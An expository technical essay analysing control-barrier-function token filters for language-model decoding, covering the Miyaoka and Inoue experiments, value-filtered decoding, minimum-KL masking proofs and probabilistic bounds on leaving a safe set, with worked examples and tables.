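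The blocklist rejects nothing while the text is warm, but the sampler may eventually draw the token that turns it lukewarm. If that happens halfway through a 30-token text, the blocklist rejects 150 tokens over the remaining 15 steps. The mild filter rejects the one token that would turn the text lukewarm at each step, so the text stays warm with about 30 rejections. The strict filter also rejects tokens that cause harmless dips, for a total of about 90. As in the experiment, the blocklist rejects the most tokens and the mild filter the fewest.

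The braking car with γ = 0 followed the same pattern, with no intervention at first and very hard braking later. For robots, Zeng and colleagues recommend a decay factor at which the rule excludes some, but not all, of the states the robot could reach. The mild filter in the invented example comes close to this, since it excludes only the one change of tone that causes trouble later.

The saving depends on the text keeping its tone, though. If the score were as likely to fall as to rise from any level, the filter would have to reject tokens constantly to hold it high, and a stricter filter would tend to reject more tokens overall. Miyaoka and Inoue offer no theory of how many interventions to expect, and list one as future work.

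### Clusters in the score

They do have some evidence that tone persists. After noticing that the score tends to stay within a narrow range, they plotted the current score and the change in score against each other for each token selected. Without a filter, the points form two clusters, with some points at negative scores. The blocklist also produces two clusters. The mild barrier filter produces one strong cluster and one faint one, and the strict filter produces only one.

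Miyaoka and Inoue compare these clusters to attractors. An attractor is a state or set of states that a dynamical system approaches from nearby and then stays close to, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. On this view, a language model can settle into more than one tone, and the decay factor determines which tones remain available.

The plots support part of this reading. The barrier condition appears as a straight line, change = −α × score, and the filter rejects any token below it. A score of 0.6 can fall by at most 0.6 under the blocklist, 0.48 under the mild filter and 0.18 under the strict filter. A strict filter can therefore prevent a sudden move from a high cluster to a lower one, even when both are inside the safe set. The text could still reach the lower cluster through a series of small falls, because the lowest score the filter allows drops as the current score drops.

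But clusters alone don't establish that there are attractors. One more word rarely changes the overall sentiment of a long text much, so the score might stay where it is because it moves slowly, with nothing pulling it back. The score also cannot exceed 1, which would make strongly positive texts pile up just below that value. To tell these explanations apart, one could insert a gloomy sentence into a cheerful text and see whether the score recovers over the next few sentences, but Miyaoka and Inoue did not try this.

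### Positive text and safe text

In their survey, Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe CBF-LLM as a filter that removes undesirable words so that the text respects safety constraints, "such as toxicity thresholds". Miyaoka and Inoue give toxicity as an example of what a barrier score could measure and explain how a developer might train a classifier for it, but their experiment tested only sentiment.

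Sentiment can be a misleading measure of safety. Cheerful instructions for making a poison might well score as positive. "Never mix bleach with ammonia" would probably score as negative or neutral, and the filter would then suppress a useful warning. Replacing the sentiment classifier with a toxicity classifier would address some of these cases, but the result would depend on that classifier's accuracy, which the 2024 experiment did not test. The sentiment classifier was trained on tweets, but the filter applied it to longer prose and, at nearly every step, to unfinished sentences.

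The experiment is also limited by its single prompt, which invites mild discouragement that a model can coherently avoid in many ways. A prompt asking for an account of a famine or a review of a bad film would leave far fewer positive continuations that make sense, so the filter would either reject most of the model's likely tokens or run out of candidates. The experiment also didn't include attempts to get around the filter, which users of a deployed system would make.

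The experiment did not include FUDGE, GeDi or DExperts, so it provides no evidence on whether the barrier condition gives better text than reweighting does. No independent judge, human or automatic, assessed whether the filtered texts were positive or well written. Miyaoka and Inoue suggested trying other language models and goals next. Their 2025 follow-up kept Llama 3 8B and the sentiment goal, but used 50 prompts and had another language model rate the texts.

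## What the safety guarantee requires of a text score

Miyaoka and Inoue claimed in 2024, and again in their 2025 paper, that their filter guarantees that the generated text always stays in the desirable set. The induction proof supports this only if the prompt has a score of at least 0 and, at every later step, at least one token satisfies the barrier condition. The proof is only about the score h, so it guarantees safe text only if text that scores at least 0 is actually safe.

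### Prompts that start outside the safe set

According to the theorem in the 2024 paper, a system stays safe for all time if h is a barrier function and every input satisfies the condition. The theorem doesn't require the system to start in a safe state, so as written it is false for a system that starts unsafe. Miyaoka and Inoue added this requirement in 2025 and chose their 50 test prompts to meet it. Each prompt was the first five tokens of a Reddit comment, and they used only prompts that the classifier scored as positive. Their results therefore provide no evidence about prompts with negative scores.

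Such prompts are common. The state includes the prompt, so a user who writes "My flight was cancelled and I'm furious" has probably put the system outside the safe set of a sentiment filter before the model writes a word. From there, the proof gives only h(k) ≥ γᵏ h(0), a floor that rises towards zero. If the prompt scores −0.5, the lowest permitted scores are:

| Tokens generated | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
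|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.45 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.016 | −0.30 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 0 | −0.0000005 | −0.06 | −0.5 |

When the score is negative, a smaller γ is the stricter setting. With γ = 0, the first token has to make the whole text positive, and after an angry complaint there may be no word that does so. With γ = 1, the text may stay as negative as the prompt forever. An operator who sets γ close to 1 out of caution therefore gets a strict filter for cheerful users and a lenient one for angry users. The proof does not require the same γ on both sides of zero, so a designer could choose a different value for negative scores.

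A designer could also score the answer without the prompt. But then the classifier can't tell what a bare "yes" agrees to.

### Steps with no permitted token

A function h is a control barrier function only if a suitable input exists. Cosner and colleagues require such an input at every state in their discrete-time definition. Miyaoka and Inoue include the requirement when they introduce barrier functions for vehicles, but they don't show that their sentiment score satisfies it, so the score is what Freire and Nicotra call a candidate.

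The 2024 algorithm's loop has no exit condition for when fewer than K tokens pass. In the five-token example with γ = 1 and K = 2, the filter accepts only E and then looks for a sixth token, which doesn't exist. The 2025 algorithm has the same loop. A second algorithm in the 2025 paper samples sequences of several tokens until K of them pass, so it would run forever if none could pass.

With a real vocabulary, the filter is more likely to search for a very long time than to run out of tokens. In the 2025 experiment, the filter with γ = 1 rejected about 10,500 tokens per text, an average of at least 350 per step, since each text had at most 30 new tokens.

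One possible fallback is to end the text. If the classifier scores only the words, the end-of-text token leaves the score unchanged, and an unchanged score of zero or more always satisfies the barrier condition. This fallback is therefore available from every safe state. But it may cut the text off mid-sentence, and Miyaoka and Inoue wanted to avoid halting generation.

Einbinder and colleagues use a different fallback in their value-filtered decoding. Their algorithm draws K candidate tokens from the model and accepts the first whose estimated value is at least a threshold c. If all K fail, it takes the candidate with the highest estimate, so it always produces a token, but that token may violate the condition.

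A violation of limited size does limited damage. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, mention that a robot's filter can restore feasibility with a slack variable, which is an allowed shortfall. Suppose a text filter accepts scores up to δ below the floor, so that h(k+1) ≥ γ h(k) − δ. Then a text that starts safe never scores below −δ/(1 − γ), because at that level the rule gives

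γ × (−δ/(1 − γ)) − δ = −δ/(1 − γ)

For δ = 0.1, the lowest possible score is −0.1 with γ = 0, −0.2 with γ = 0.5 and −1 with γ = 0.9. With γ = 1 the score has no lower limit, because the shortfalls add up. A high decay factor makes shortfalls more likely and slows recovery from them.

### Scores for unfinished sentences

Miyaoka and Inoue acknowledge that their classifier learned to rate whole texts and may be less accurate on fragments. For example, it should rate "It is a nice day." correctly but might misrate "It is a".

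The classifier's errors on fragments don't necessarily make the finished text unsafe. The filter checks the finished text the same way it checks every prefix, so if h is right about finished texts, any text that passes this last check is safe.

These errors affect whether the model can reach a good ending. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" A filter that rates "You are clumsy" as negative removes "clumsy", so the model can't complete the sentence. The opposite error leads to dead ends. A harm classifier might rate "To open your neighbour's door without a key, first" as harmless, although almost every sensible continuation is a burglary instruction. The filter then has to remove one sensible word after another. The braking car with γ = 0 had a similar problem, since its score didn't reflect how difficult the next few steps would be.

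Accuracy on fragments also matters when a user reads the text as it appears, or when a token limit cuts it off. Both experiments by Miyaoka and Inoue had a limit of 30 new tokens, and many of their published samples end mid-sentence, so the last check on those samples evaluated a fragment.

### The favourable case of an exact value function

A score that accounts for continuations avoids the dead ends. Let V(x) be the exact probability that the finished text will be safe if the unmodified model continues from x, and let h(x) = V(x) − c for a threshold c between 0 and 1. By the consistency rule for values, V(x) is the probability-weighted mean of the values one token later, so at least one token t has V(x ⊕ t) ≥ V(x). Choosing that token doesn't lower the score, so if h(x) is at least 0, the token satisfies the barrier condition for every γ from 0 to 1. The filter therefore always has a permitted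 token after a safe start. After an unsafe start, the argument guarantees one only for γ = 1, because smaller factors require the score to rise.

Einbinder and colleagues use the version with γ = 0, which keeps every token whose value is at least c. They assume that the permitted tokens have positive total probability at every step, and call this assumption mild when c is not too large. For an exact V, the assumption follows from the averaging argument when the prompt's value is at least c.

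The mean also shows how much probability the filter leaves. Let f be the lowest permitted value and p the total probability of the tokens that reach it. Those tokens have values of at most 1 and the others have values below f, so V(x) is at most p + (1 − p)f. Solving for p gives

p ≥ (V(x) − f) / (1 − f)

For V(x) = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the permitted tokens together have at least 80% of the probability with γ = 0, 67% with γ = 0.5 and 29% with γ = 0.9. With γ = 1 the lower bound is zero. A permitted token still exists, but it may be so improbable that a filter that checks only the more likely tokens misses it.

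Suppose that the text has a maximum length, and that a text cut off there counts as finished. A finished text has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not. The filter keeps the value at or above c, which is greater than zero, so every finished text has a value of 1 and is safe, however small c is. Einbinder and colleagues prove that the filtered model finishes safely with probability at least c from any prefix it reaches, but under their own assumptions this probability is 1. Without a maximum length, a text could continue forever with its value above c.

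The threshold still affects how early the filter steps in. With c = 0.01, the model may write its way to a prefix from which 99 of 100 continuations are unsafe, and the filter then has to force it onto the remaining one. A high threshold prevents this but interferes with more texts that would have turned out well. Einbinder and colleagues derive a bound on that interference, and there is a short way to see why it holds. Let s be the probability that the unmodified model finishes a given prompt safely. Of the texts whose value ever drops below c, more than a fraction 1 − c end up unsafe. Since unsafe texts have a total probability of 1 − s, texts with such a drop have a total probability of at most (1 − s)/(1 − c). Fewer than a fraction c of them end safely. Among all safe texts, the share that the filter would have disturbed is therefore at most

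(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − s) / s)

If the model answers a prompt safely 90% of the time, the bound is 2.8% for c = 0.2, 11% for c = 0.5 and 44% for c = 0.8.

Reweighting token probabilities would also be safe with an exact value function. FUDGE multiplies each token's probability by a classifier's estimate for the extended prefix. If the estimates were exact, any token that completed an unsafe text would get a weight of zero. The guarantee here comes from the exact values, and the barrier condition is only one way to use them.

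An ordinary whole-text classifier need not score a prefix at the mean of its scores after one more token, as an exact value function would. In the five-token example, the prefix scores 0.5, but the mean score after one more token is 0.285. The filter could satisfy γ = 1 there only because the vocabulary happened to contain E. Without E, the highest available score is 0.45, so no token satisfies the condition when γ is above 0.9.

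### Errors in the estimated value

Nobody has the exact V for a real model, so filters use an estimate V̂. Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than e. Some next token has a true value of at least V(x), so its estimate is at least V(x) − e. The estimate for the current prefix may be as high as V(x) + e, so even the best token may lower the estimate by up to 2e. For example, with e = 0.05, a prefix with a true value of 0.70 may have an estimate of 0.75, while its best continuation has the same true value and an estimate of 0.65.

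This loss uses up the margin that the barrier condition allows. A permitted token certainly exists only if

(1 − γ)(V̂(x) − c) ≥ 2e

With e = 0.05, the estimate must exceed the threshold by 0.1 for γ = 0 and by 0.2 for γ = 0.5. For γ = 0.9, it must exceed the threshold by 1, which is impossible for any c above zero. So when the decay factor is high, even a small error means the filter is no longer guaranteed to be able to continue.

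The losses can also accumulate. If the decoder always picks the token with the highest estimate, the true value may fall by as much as 2e at each step. In the worst case, a true value that starts at 0.9 reaches zero after nine tokens.

If the filter finds a permitted token at every step, the finished text is still safe when c is larger than e. Its estimated value is at least c, so its true value is at least c − e, which is above zero and must therefore be 1. But the bound e has to hold for every text the filter might accept, which is a much stronger requirement than good average accuracy. The filter admits tokens because their estimates are high, so it tends to let through the ones the estimator overrates. The scorers that Mudgal and colleagues trained picked the preferred response only about 63% of the time, and it would not be surprising if their worst-case error were well above 0.5.

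Einbinder and colleagues argue that a hard threshold is more robust to errors than exponential reweighting. They measure the effect of errors by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of tokens. For reweighting with strength λ, errors of up to e can shift the distribution by at most tanh(λe/2). With e = 0.05, that is 0.05 for λ = 2 and 0.24 for λ = 10. With a hard threshold c, an error can change whether a token is permitted only if the token's true value is within e of c. The distribution stays the same if there are no such tokens, but it can change completely if all the permitted tokens are just above c.

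The unfavourable case may be common in text, because most single tokens hardly change the chance that a long answer will end safely. When a prefix has a value close to c, most of its continuations probably do too.

To test robustness, Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the estimates from a small network that takes the language model's activations as input. The noise ranged up to twice the estimate's normal variation within a text. They used prompts from three public datasets, and another language model judged harm.

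| Dataset | Unmodified model | Filter, no noise | Filter, most noise | Reweighting, no noise | Reweighting, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87% |

The percentages are the shares of answers the judge rated harmless, with standard errors of about two percentage points. The filter did better than reweighting in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and noise level, though several of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Even without added noise, the filter fell well short of the 100% that exact values would give.

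The experiment provides little evidence about whether reweighting amplifies errors, because it used a reweighting strength of only λ = 0.2. At that strength, a token with value 1 gains 22% relative to a token with value 0, which is too little to amplify much noise or add much safety. A comparison at λ = 10 would have tested the argument more directly.

### Requiring the condition only on average

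Reweighting can enforce a softer barrier condition, in which the average next score has to reach the floor but individual tokens may fall below it:

Σₜ Q(t) h(x ⊕ t) ≥ γ h(x)

Q is the distribution that the sampler uses. Einbinder and colleagues identify the Q that satisfies a constraint of this type with the smallest KL divergence from the original distribution P. If P already satisfies the constraint, Q equals P. Otherwise, Q is an exponential reweighting of P, Q(t) ∝ P(t) exp(λ h(x ⊕ t)), with λ just large enough for the average of h under Q to equal the required level.

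In the five-token example, the prefix scores 0.5, so the floor is 0.2 for γ = 0.4 and 0.4 for γ = 0.8. The original average is 0.285.

| Token | Score after appending | Original | Average rule, γ = 0.4 | Average rule, γ = 0.8 | Hard filter, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.573 | 0.889 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.209 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.081 | 0 |
| D | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0 |
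| E | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.123 | 0.111 |

With γ = 0.4, the average rule changes nothing, even though D is unsafe and has a 10% probability. With γ = 0.8, λ has to be about 3.6, and D still has a probability of about 1.4%. If the same choice came up at each of 30 steps, the sampler would pick D at least once in about a third of texts.

The softer rule doesn't help with feasibility, because an average can't exceed the best individual score. If every token is below the floor, every possible average is too. The rule's only benefit is that it preserves more of the original distribution when some tokens meet the floor.

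With an exact value function, the softer rule changes nothing while the score is at least 0. The unmodified model already keeps the average next score equal to the current one, which satisfies the rule for every γ. With γ = 1, this also satisfies the rule at negative scores, so the rule never intervenes, and a model that starts from a prompt with a value of 0.7 still produces unsafe text 30% of the time. A smaller γ requires the average to rise once the score is negative, but by then the text has already left the safe set.

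Einbinder and colleagues also study a version with a fixed level c, where the average next value must be at least c at every prefix. They prove that the finished text is then safe with probability at least c. The condition is hard to meet because it also applies to prefixes that follow an unlucky draw. Once the text contains something that no continuation can make safe, all later values are zero and no reweighting can raise their average. Exponential reweighting doesn't exclude the tokens that lead to such text, so its own output can violate the condition.

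Miyaoka and Inoue suggest another relaxation, in which each sampled token may violate the hard condition with some small probability. If that probability is 1%, about 26% of 30-token texts and 99% of 500-token texts would contain at least one violation. A token can violate the condition without making the score negative, but the proof no longer rules out a negative score.

### Bounding the chance of leaving the safe set

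The average rule limits the probability that the score ever becomes negative. Cosner and colleagues proved this bound in 2023 for robots subject to random pushes, building on earlier work by Kushner. In 2024 they gave a shorter proof that carries over directly to text.

Suppose the score is never higher than M and the text has K more tokens to go. After k tokens, define

W(k) = M − γᴷ⁻ᵏ h(k)

W(k) is never negative, because h(k) is at most M and the power of γ is at most 1. It also doesn't rise on average. The average rule says that the mean of h(k+1) is at least γ h(k), so the mean of W(k+1) is at most

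M − γᴷ⁻ᵏ⁻¹ × γ h(k) = W(k)

Ville's inequality applies to any quantity that is never negative and is not expected to increase at any step. The probability that such a quantity ever exceeds a level L is at most its starting value divided by L. For example, suppose a gambler can't go into debt and plays only fair or unfavourable games. If she starts with 10 coins, her chance of ever holding more than 50 is at most one in five, because otherwise she could come out ahead on average by stopping once she passed 50.

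If the score becomes negative at some step, W exceeds M at that step, provided γ is above zero. Its starting value is M − γᴷ h(0). The probability of leaving the safe set within K tokens is therefore at most

1 − γᴷ h(0)/M

For h(0) = 0.6 and M = 1, the bound is 0.40 for text of any length when γ = 1, and 0.78 over 100 tokens when γ = 0.99. In the hard filter, a decay factor of γ = 0 is enough to keep the score from becoming negative, but under the average rule it gives no protection after the first token.

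In their 2023 simulations, Cosner and colleagues found that robots left the safe set much less often than the bound allows. But the bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose that every token either raises the score to 1 or drops it just below zero, with probabilities that only just satisfy the average rule. From a score of 0.6 with γ = 0.99, the text stays safe through the first token with probability 0.99 × 0.6 and through each later one with probability 0.99. Its chance of staying safe for 100 tokens is 0.22, which is equal to the bound.

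The further assumption in the 2024 paper is that the score moves in small steps. Let δ be the furthest that the score can fall below its expected value in one step, and σ the largest standard deviation of a step. With a = γᴷ h(0)/δ and b = Kσ²/δ², a result called Freedman's inequality limits the exit probability to

(b/(a + b))ᵃ⁺ᵇ × eᵃ

This version needs no upper limit on the score. For h(0) = 0.6, K = 100, δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.02, the bound falls from 40% to 4% with γ = 1, but only from 78% to 60% with γ = 0.99. Using these figures for text requires knowing how far a single token can lower the classifier's score. One "not" can lower a sentiment score by almost its whole range, and with δ = 1 and the same σ, the bound for γ = 1 rises to 31%.

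## November 2025: the minimum-change proof and a wider test

In November 2025, Miyaoka and Inoue published an extended version of their 2024 paper. It uses the same one-step filter, which checks tokens in order of probability, keeps the first K that satisfy the barrier condition and renormalizes. The new paper adds a proof that masking and renormalizing is the smallest possible change to the probabilities, a test on 50 prompts instead of one, and a variant that screens several tokens at once.

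The same researchers had already published some of this in March 2025 in a Japanese conference paper, Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), *アドオン型の LLMアライメント* ("Add-on LLM alignment"). It gives the optimization problem and its solution without the proof. Its experiment used different prompts and a different judge, so it is a rough check on the later experiment.

### Masking as the smallest change

If the barrier condition has to hold whichever token the sampler draws, every failing token must have zero probability. The filter could still divide the probability among the passing tokens in many ways, such as equally or all to the token with the most positive sentiment. Of these distributions, Miyaoka and Inoue look for the Q with the smallest KL(Q ‖ P), where P is the model's own distribution.

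Let A be the set of passing tokens and Z their total probability under P. Masking and renormalizing gives Q*(t) = P(t)/Z for tokens in A and zero for the rest. Any Q that satisfies the condition is also zero outside A, and inside A we can write P(t) as Z · Q*(t). Therefore

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(t) ln( Q(t) / (Z · Q*(t)) ) = KL(Q ‖ Q*) − ln Z

where the sum runs over A. The second term doesn't depend on Q. The first is never negative, and it is zero only when Q = Q*. So masking and renormalizing is the unique minimum, and its cost is −ln Z.

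*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026), a paper on models whose output must follow a grammar, uses this short derivation. Miyaoka and Inoue's proof is longer. They first show that every passing token has a nonzero probability at the minimum, because raising a probability slightly above zero would steeply reduce the divergence. They then use a Lagrange multiplier, a standard method for minimizing under a constraint, to show that every passing token's probability must be scaled by the same factor.

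The result predates text filters. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a paper on storing uncertain readings of scanned documents, proves it for any set of strings. The barrier condition only determines which tokens belong to A, so a blocklist that renormalizes is a minimum-change filter in the same sense. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one value of γ to another.

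### The cost of a single step

In the earlier five-token example, the prefix scored 0.5 and tokens A to E had probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The costs are:

| γ | Passing tokens | Allowed probability Z | Cost, −ln Z | Cost with K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, E | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.431 |
| 0.4 | A, B, E | 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.431 |
| 1 | E | 0.05 | 2.996 | – |

Renormalizing divides each surviving token's probability by Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens, so the KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is ln(1/Z). With γ = 1, E becomes 20 times as likely as before, and the divergence is ln 20, or about 2.996. The divergence grows without limit as Z approaches zero.

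Other ways of satisfying the condition change the distribution more. With γ = 0.4, giving A, B and E equal probability produces a change of 0.668, and always choosing A produces a change of 0.916.

The last column shows what happens when the filter stops after accepting two tokens. It keeps A and B, which have a total probability of 0.65, and the change to the model's distribution rises to 0.431 for both γ = 0 and γ = 0.4. The two rules produce the same distribution, and truncation accounts for most of the change at γ = 0. So the algorithm that Miyaoka and Inoue run doesn't reach the optimum in their theorem unless K or fewer tokens pass. Keeping the K most probable passing tokens is still the smallest change among distributions that use at most K passing tokens. Ordinary top-K sampling, which has no barrier condition, also changes the distribution by truncating it.

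The algorithm already sums the accepted probabilities to renormalize them, so recording how much each step changes the model's distribution would take almost no extra computation. The paper reports the number of rejected tokens instead.

### Many smallest steps

The theorem is about one token. For a whole text, the KL divergence is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the texts that the modified model writes. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a method that modifies activations. If the divergence were 0.357 at every step of a 30-token text, the total would be 10.7, which is above the level of 10 at which Mudgal and colleagues stopped comparing methods.

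Making the smallest change at each step also doesn't produce the smallest total change. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example. A model writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the text is valid if it contains exactly one 1, so the valid texts are 001, 010 and 100. Applying the theorem to whole texts gives each valid text a probability of 1/3, for a total change of −ln(3/8), or about 0.98.

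A filter that works digit by digit masks a digit only when that digit can't lead to a valid text. Both first digits can, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. After a 1, the rest must be 00, so 100 has probability 1/2, while 001 and 010 each have probability 1/4. The total KL divergence from the unfiltered distribution is 1.04 nats.

The filter gets the first digit's probabilities wrong. Half of all continuations are valid after a 0 but only a quarter after a 1, so the first digit should be 0 two-thirds of the time. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that masking gives the correct next-token probabilities only when every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid text. Otherwise each token's probability has to be multiplied by that chance, which is FUDGE's rule with an exact value function. Therefore, if the only requirement is that the finished text be safe, exact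 reweighting changes the model's texts the least, and masking one token at a time generally changes them more than necessary.

The error also has a consistent direction. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that step-by-step masking divides each valid text's original probability by the product of the total probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step. That product is 1/4 for 100 and 1/2 for the other two texts, so 100 comes out twice as likely. The texts that a barrier filter boosts most, which may well be the least natural ones, are those that pass through points where it removed most of the model's probability.

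### Fifty prompts from Reddit

For the main experiment, Miyaoka and Inoue kept the model, classifier and settings of the 2024 test, including K = 30. They took the first five tokens of 50 randomly chosen Reddit comments that met three conditions: the comment had more than ten tokens, the classifier scored its first five tokens as positive, and the unfiltered model's continuation of those five tokens scored negative on h.

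The third condition selects prompts on which the unfiltered model had already failed at least once. This gives the filter something to correct, but it probably also makes the gain over unfiltered text larger than it would be on ordinary prompts.

OpenAI's language model GPT-5-mini rated each text from 0 to 10 for naturalness and positiveness, and the researchers divided the ratings by 10. For naturalness, they told the model to consider conversational phrasing, a logical sequence of ideas and suitable vocabulary. For positiveness, they told it to identify positive words and phrases and assess their frequency, distribution and context.

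| Setting | Rejected tokens per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| γ = 0 | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| γ = 0.2 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.6 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| γ = 1 | about 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

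Miyaoka and Inoue conclude that γ trades positiveness against naturalness and the number of rejected tokens, and that it should lie strictly between 0 and 1. They recommend against γ = 1, which they call the blocklist, but the blocklist is actually γ = 0. The 2024 paper correctly equated the blocklist with α = 1, so they may have kept the 1 by mistake when they changed the notation from α to γ.

The mistake matters because the results are poor for γ = 1 but not for the actual blocklist, γ = 0. With γ = 0, naturalness is 0.358 and positiveness is 0.368, compared with 0.364 and 0.363 for γ = 0.4, the filter setting with the highest naturalness. The experiment therefore shows no clear benefit from a positive decay factor.

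Most of the differences in naturalness could be due to chance. The paper gives no measure of spread, but in the March experiment the standard deviations were 0.17 without a filter and 0.21 with one. With a similar spread and one text per prompt, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.04, and the largest gap in naturalness is 0.051. In positiveness, only the unfiltered model and γ = 1 differ clearly from the rest.

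The rejection counts also don't rise or fall steadily with γ. The results partly support the 2024 finding that a mild barrier filter rejects fewer tokens than a blocklist. γ = 0.2 rejected 19% fewer than γ = 0, but γ = 0.4 rejected 27% more and γ = 0.8 rejected 56% more. A few difficult prompts could account for much of this, because one text with thousands of rejections would considerably change an average over 50 texts.

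The jump at γ = 1 is so large that it doesn't require that explanation. At a score of 0.95, the filter with γ = 0.8 lets the next score fall to 0.76, while the filter with γ = 1 rejects any fall. Even a word with no effect on the tone may lower the classifier's output by a thousandth, and whenever the score rises, the higher score becomes the new minimum. One sample written under this rule ends in the hashtags "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa".

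The other settings increase the time per token by only 18% to 24%, although they run the classifier at least 30 times for each token. The increase was almost the same in the March experiment, from 0.113 to 0.137 seconds.

### Positive to the classifier, less so to the judge

Every filtered text started with a positive score and obeyed the barrier condition, so its score stayed at zero or above. Yet GPT-5-mini gave these texts an average positiveness of only 0.35 to 0.39 for γ between 0 and 0.8.

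The judge didn't necessarily consider them negative, because its rating is not a probability and the paper doesn't define a pass mark. The barrier condition is also easy to meet, since a text only just inside the safe set qualifies. The classifier scores the prompt along with the continuation, so a friendly prompt can make up for a bland continuation. For example, given the prompt "I agree with you on" and γ = 0.2, the model wrote about having read a lot of someone's "stuff".

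The judge's rating hardly changes with γ, which is harder to explain. In 2024, a strict filter kept the scores in a single cluster, whereas the blocklist let them settle into two. If a higher score meant a more positive text, raising γ from 0 to 0.8 should have improved the rating noticeably, but the rating rose only from 0.368 to 0.385. Either the average barrier score barely changed, or it changed in ways the judge didn't recognize as more positive. The paper doesn't report average barrier scores, so both explanations remain possible.

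The published samples suggest that the filter sometimes favours malformed text because the classifier misjudges it. One text generated with γ = 0 contains "I've seen far too manu 3D games". The word "many" is much likelier than "manu" after "far too", so the sampler would almost never choose "manu" if both were available. The classifier may have treated "far too many" as a complaint but failed to recognize the misspelling. Another text has "detracto's" where "detractors" would fit, and a filtered sample in the March paper mentions "people in their 2,0,0,0s". Entesari and colleagues warn that optimizing against an imperfect reward can favour outputs that exploit the evaluator. A masking filter doesn't maximize the score, but it also relies only on the classifier to decide which tokens to allow.

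The judge also has weaknesses. Its instructions strongly emphasize counting positive words, which may help explain the high positiveness rating at γ = 1. It also rated the naturalness of those texts almost the same as that of the texts at γ = 0.8, although the hashtag sample hardly reads like normal prose. Miyaoka and Inoue call for more objective evaluation. Comparing human ratings of the same texts with the barrier score and the judge's rating would show how much each contributes to the gap.

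In the March experiment, GPT-4 judged naturalness using the same instructions. The 100 prompts were the first five tokens of randomly chosen Reddit comments, and γ was 0.4. Naturalness was 0.62 without the filter and 0.59 with it. The difference was again small, but both values were far above those in November. The filter reduced the share of texts with a negative final barrier score from 65% to zero.

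The March paper doesn't list any requirement that the prompts score as positive, and openings such as "The idea with most quality" look neutral. Some texts therefore probably started outside the safe set, and all 100 ended inside it. The barrier condition alone doesn't guarantee that outcome, and the November test can't show it.

### Screening several tokens at once

The one-step filter can block sentences that turn positive only at the end, such as "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" Miyaoka and Inoue therefore propose a version that lets the model write H tokens before the classifier checks the result:

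1. Let the unmodified model continue the prefix x by H tokens, which gives a block y.
2. Keep the block if h(x ⊕ y) ≥ γ h(x), and otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat until K blocks have passed.
4. Choose one of them at random, with chances proportional to the model's probabilities for the blocks, and append it.

Only the scores at the ends of blocks have to satisfy the condition, so the score may be negative inside a block. The invariance proof still covers a text that stops at the end of a block.

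The experiment used blocks of three tokens (H = 3), which is too short for the paper's example. Starting from "You are", the first three tokens might be "clumsy", a comma and "but", and a classifier would probably still rate the result as negative. If every word and punctuation mark is one token, the block must be eight tokens long to reach the end of the sentence.

Longer blocks also reduce the problem with the three digits. If a block covers the whole text and the filter accepts the first one that passes, 001, 010 and 100 each have a probability of 1/3, which is the smallest possible change. This takes 2.7 attempts on average, but the number rises quickly when few texts pass, and each attempt runs the language model again. The one-step filter runs the language model once per token and repeats only the classifier.

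However, step 4 moves the algorithm away from the minimum. The model already produces probable blocks more often, so choosing among them by probability counts their probability twice. Suppose only two blocks can pass and one is three times as probable as the other. The minimum-change distribution gives them 75% and 25%. The algorithm chooses the likelier block 84% of the time with K = 2, and would choose it 90% of the time with a very large K. Accepting the first passing block would give the correct 75% and need fewer samples.

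Miyaoka and Inoue compared this version with blockwise best-of-K, which keeps the highest-scoring of K blocks even if all of them are negative. They used the same 50 prompts and set α to 0.8 (γ = 0.2).

| K | Method | Non-positive texts | Naturalness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Barrier filter | 0% | 0.722 | 0.157 |
| 2 | Best-of-K | 30% | 0.592 | 0.309 |
| 4 | Barrier filter | 0% | 0.718 | 0.333 |
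| 4 | Best-of-K | 2% | 0.695 | 0.655 |
| 5 | Barrier filter | 0% | 0.727 | 0.419 |
| 5 | Best-of-K | 0% | 0.701 | 1.05 |

The failure rate comes from the same classifier that the barrier filter uses, so the filter's failure rates of zero follow from its design. They confirm that the filter found enough passing blocks for every prompt. The failure rates for best-of-K are more informative, and they reached zero by K = 5. The practical case for the barrier filter is therefore strongest when the operator can generate only a few samples. No separate judge rated these texts for positiveness.

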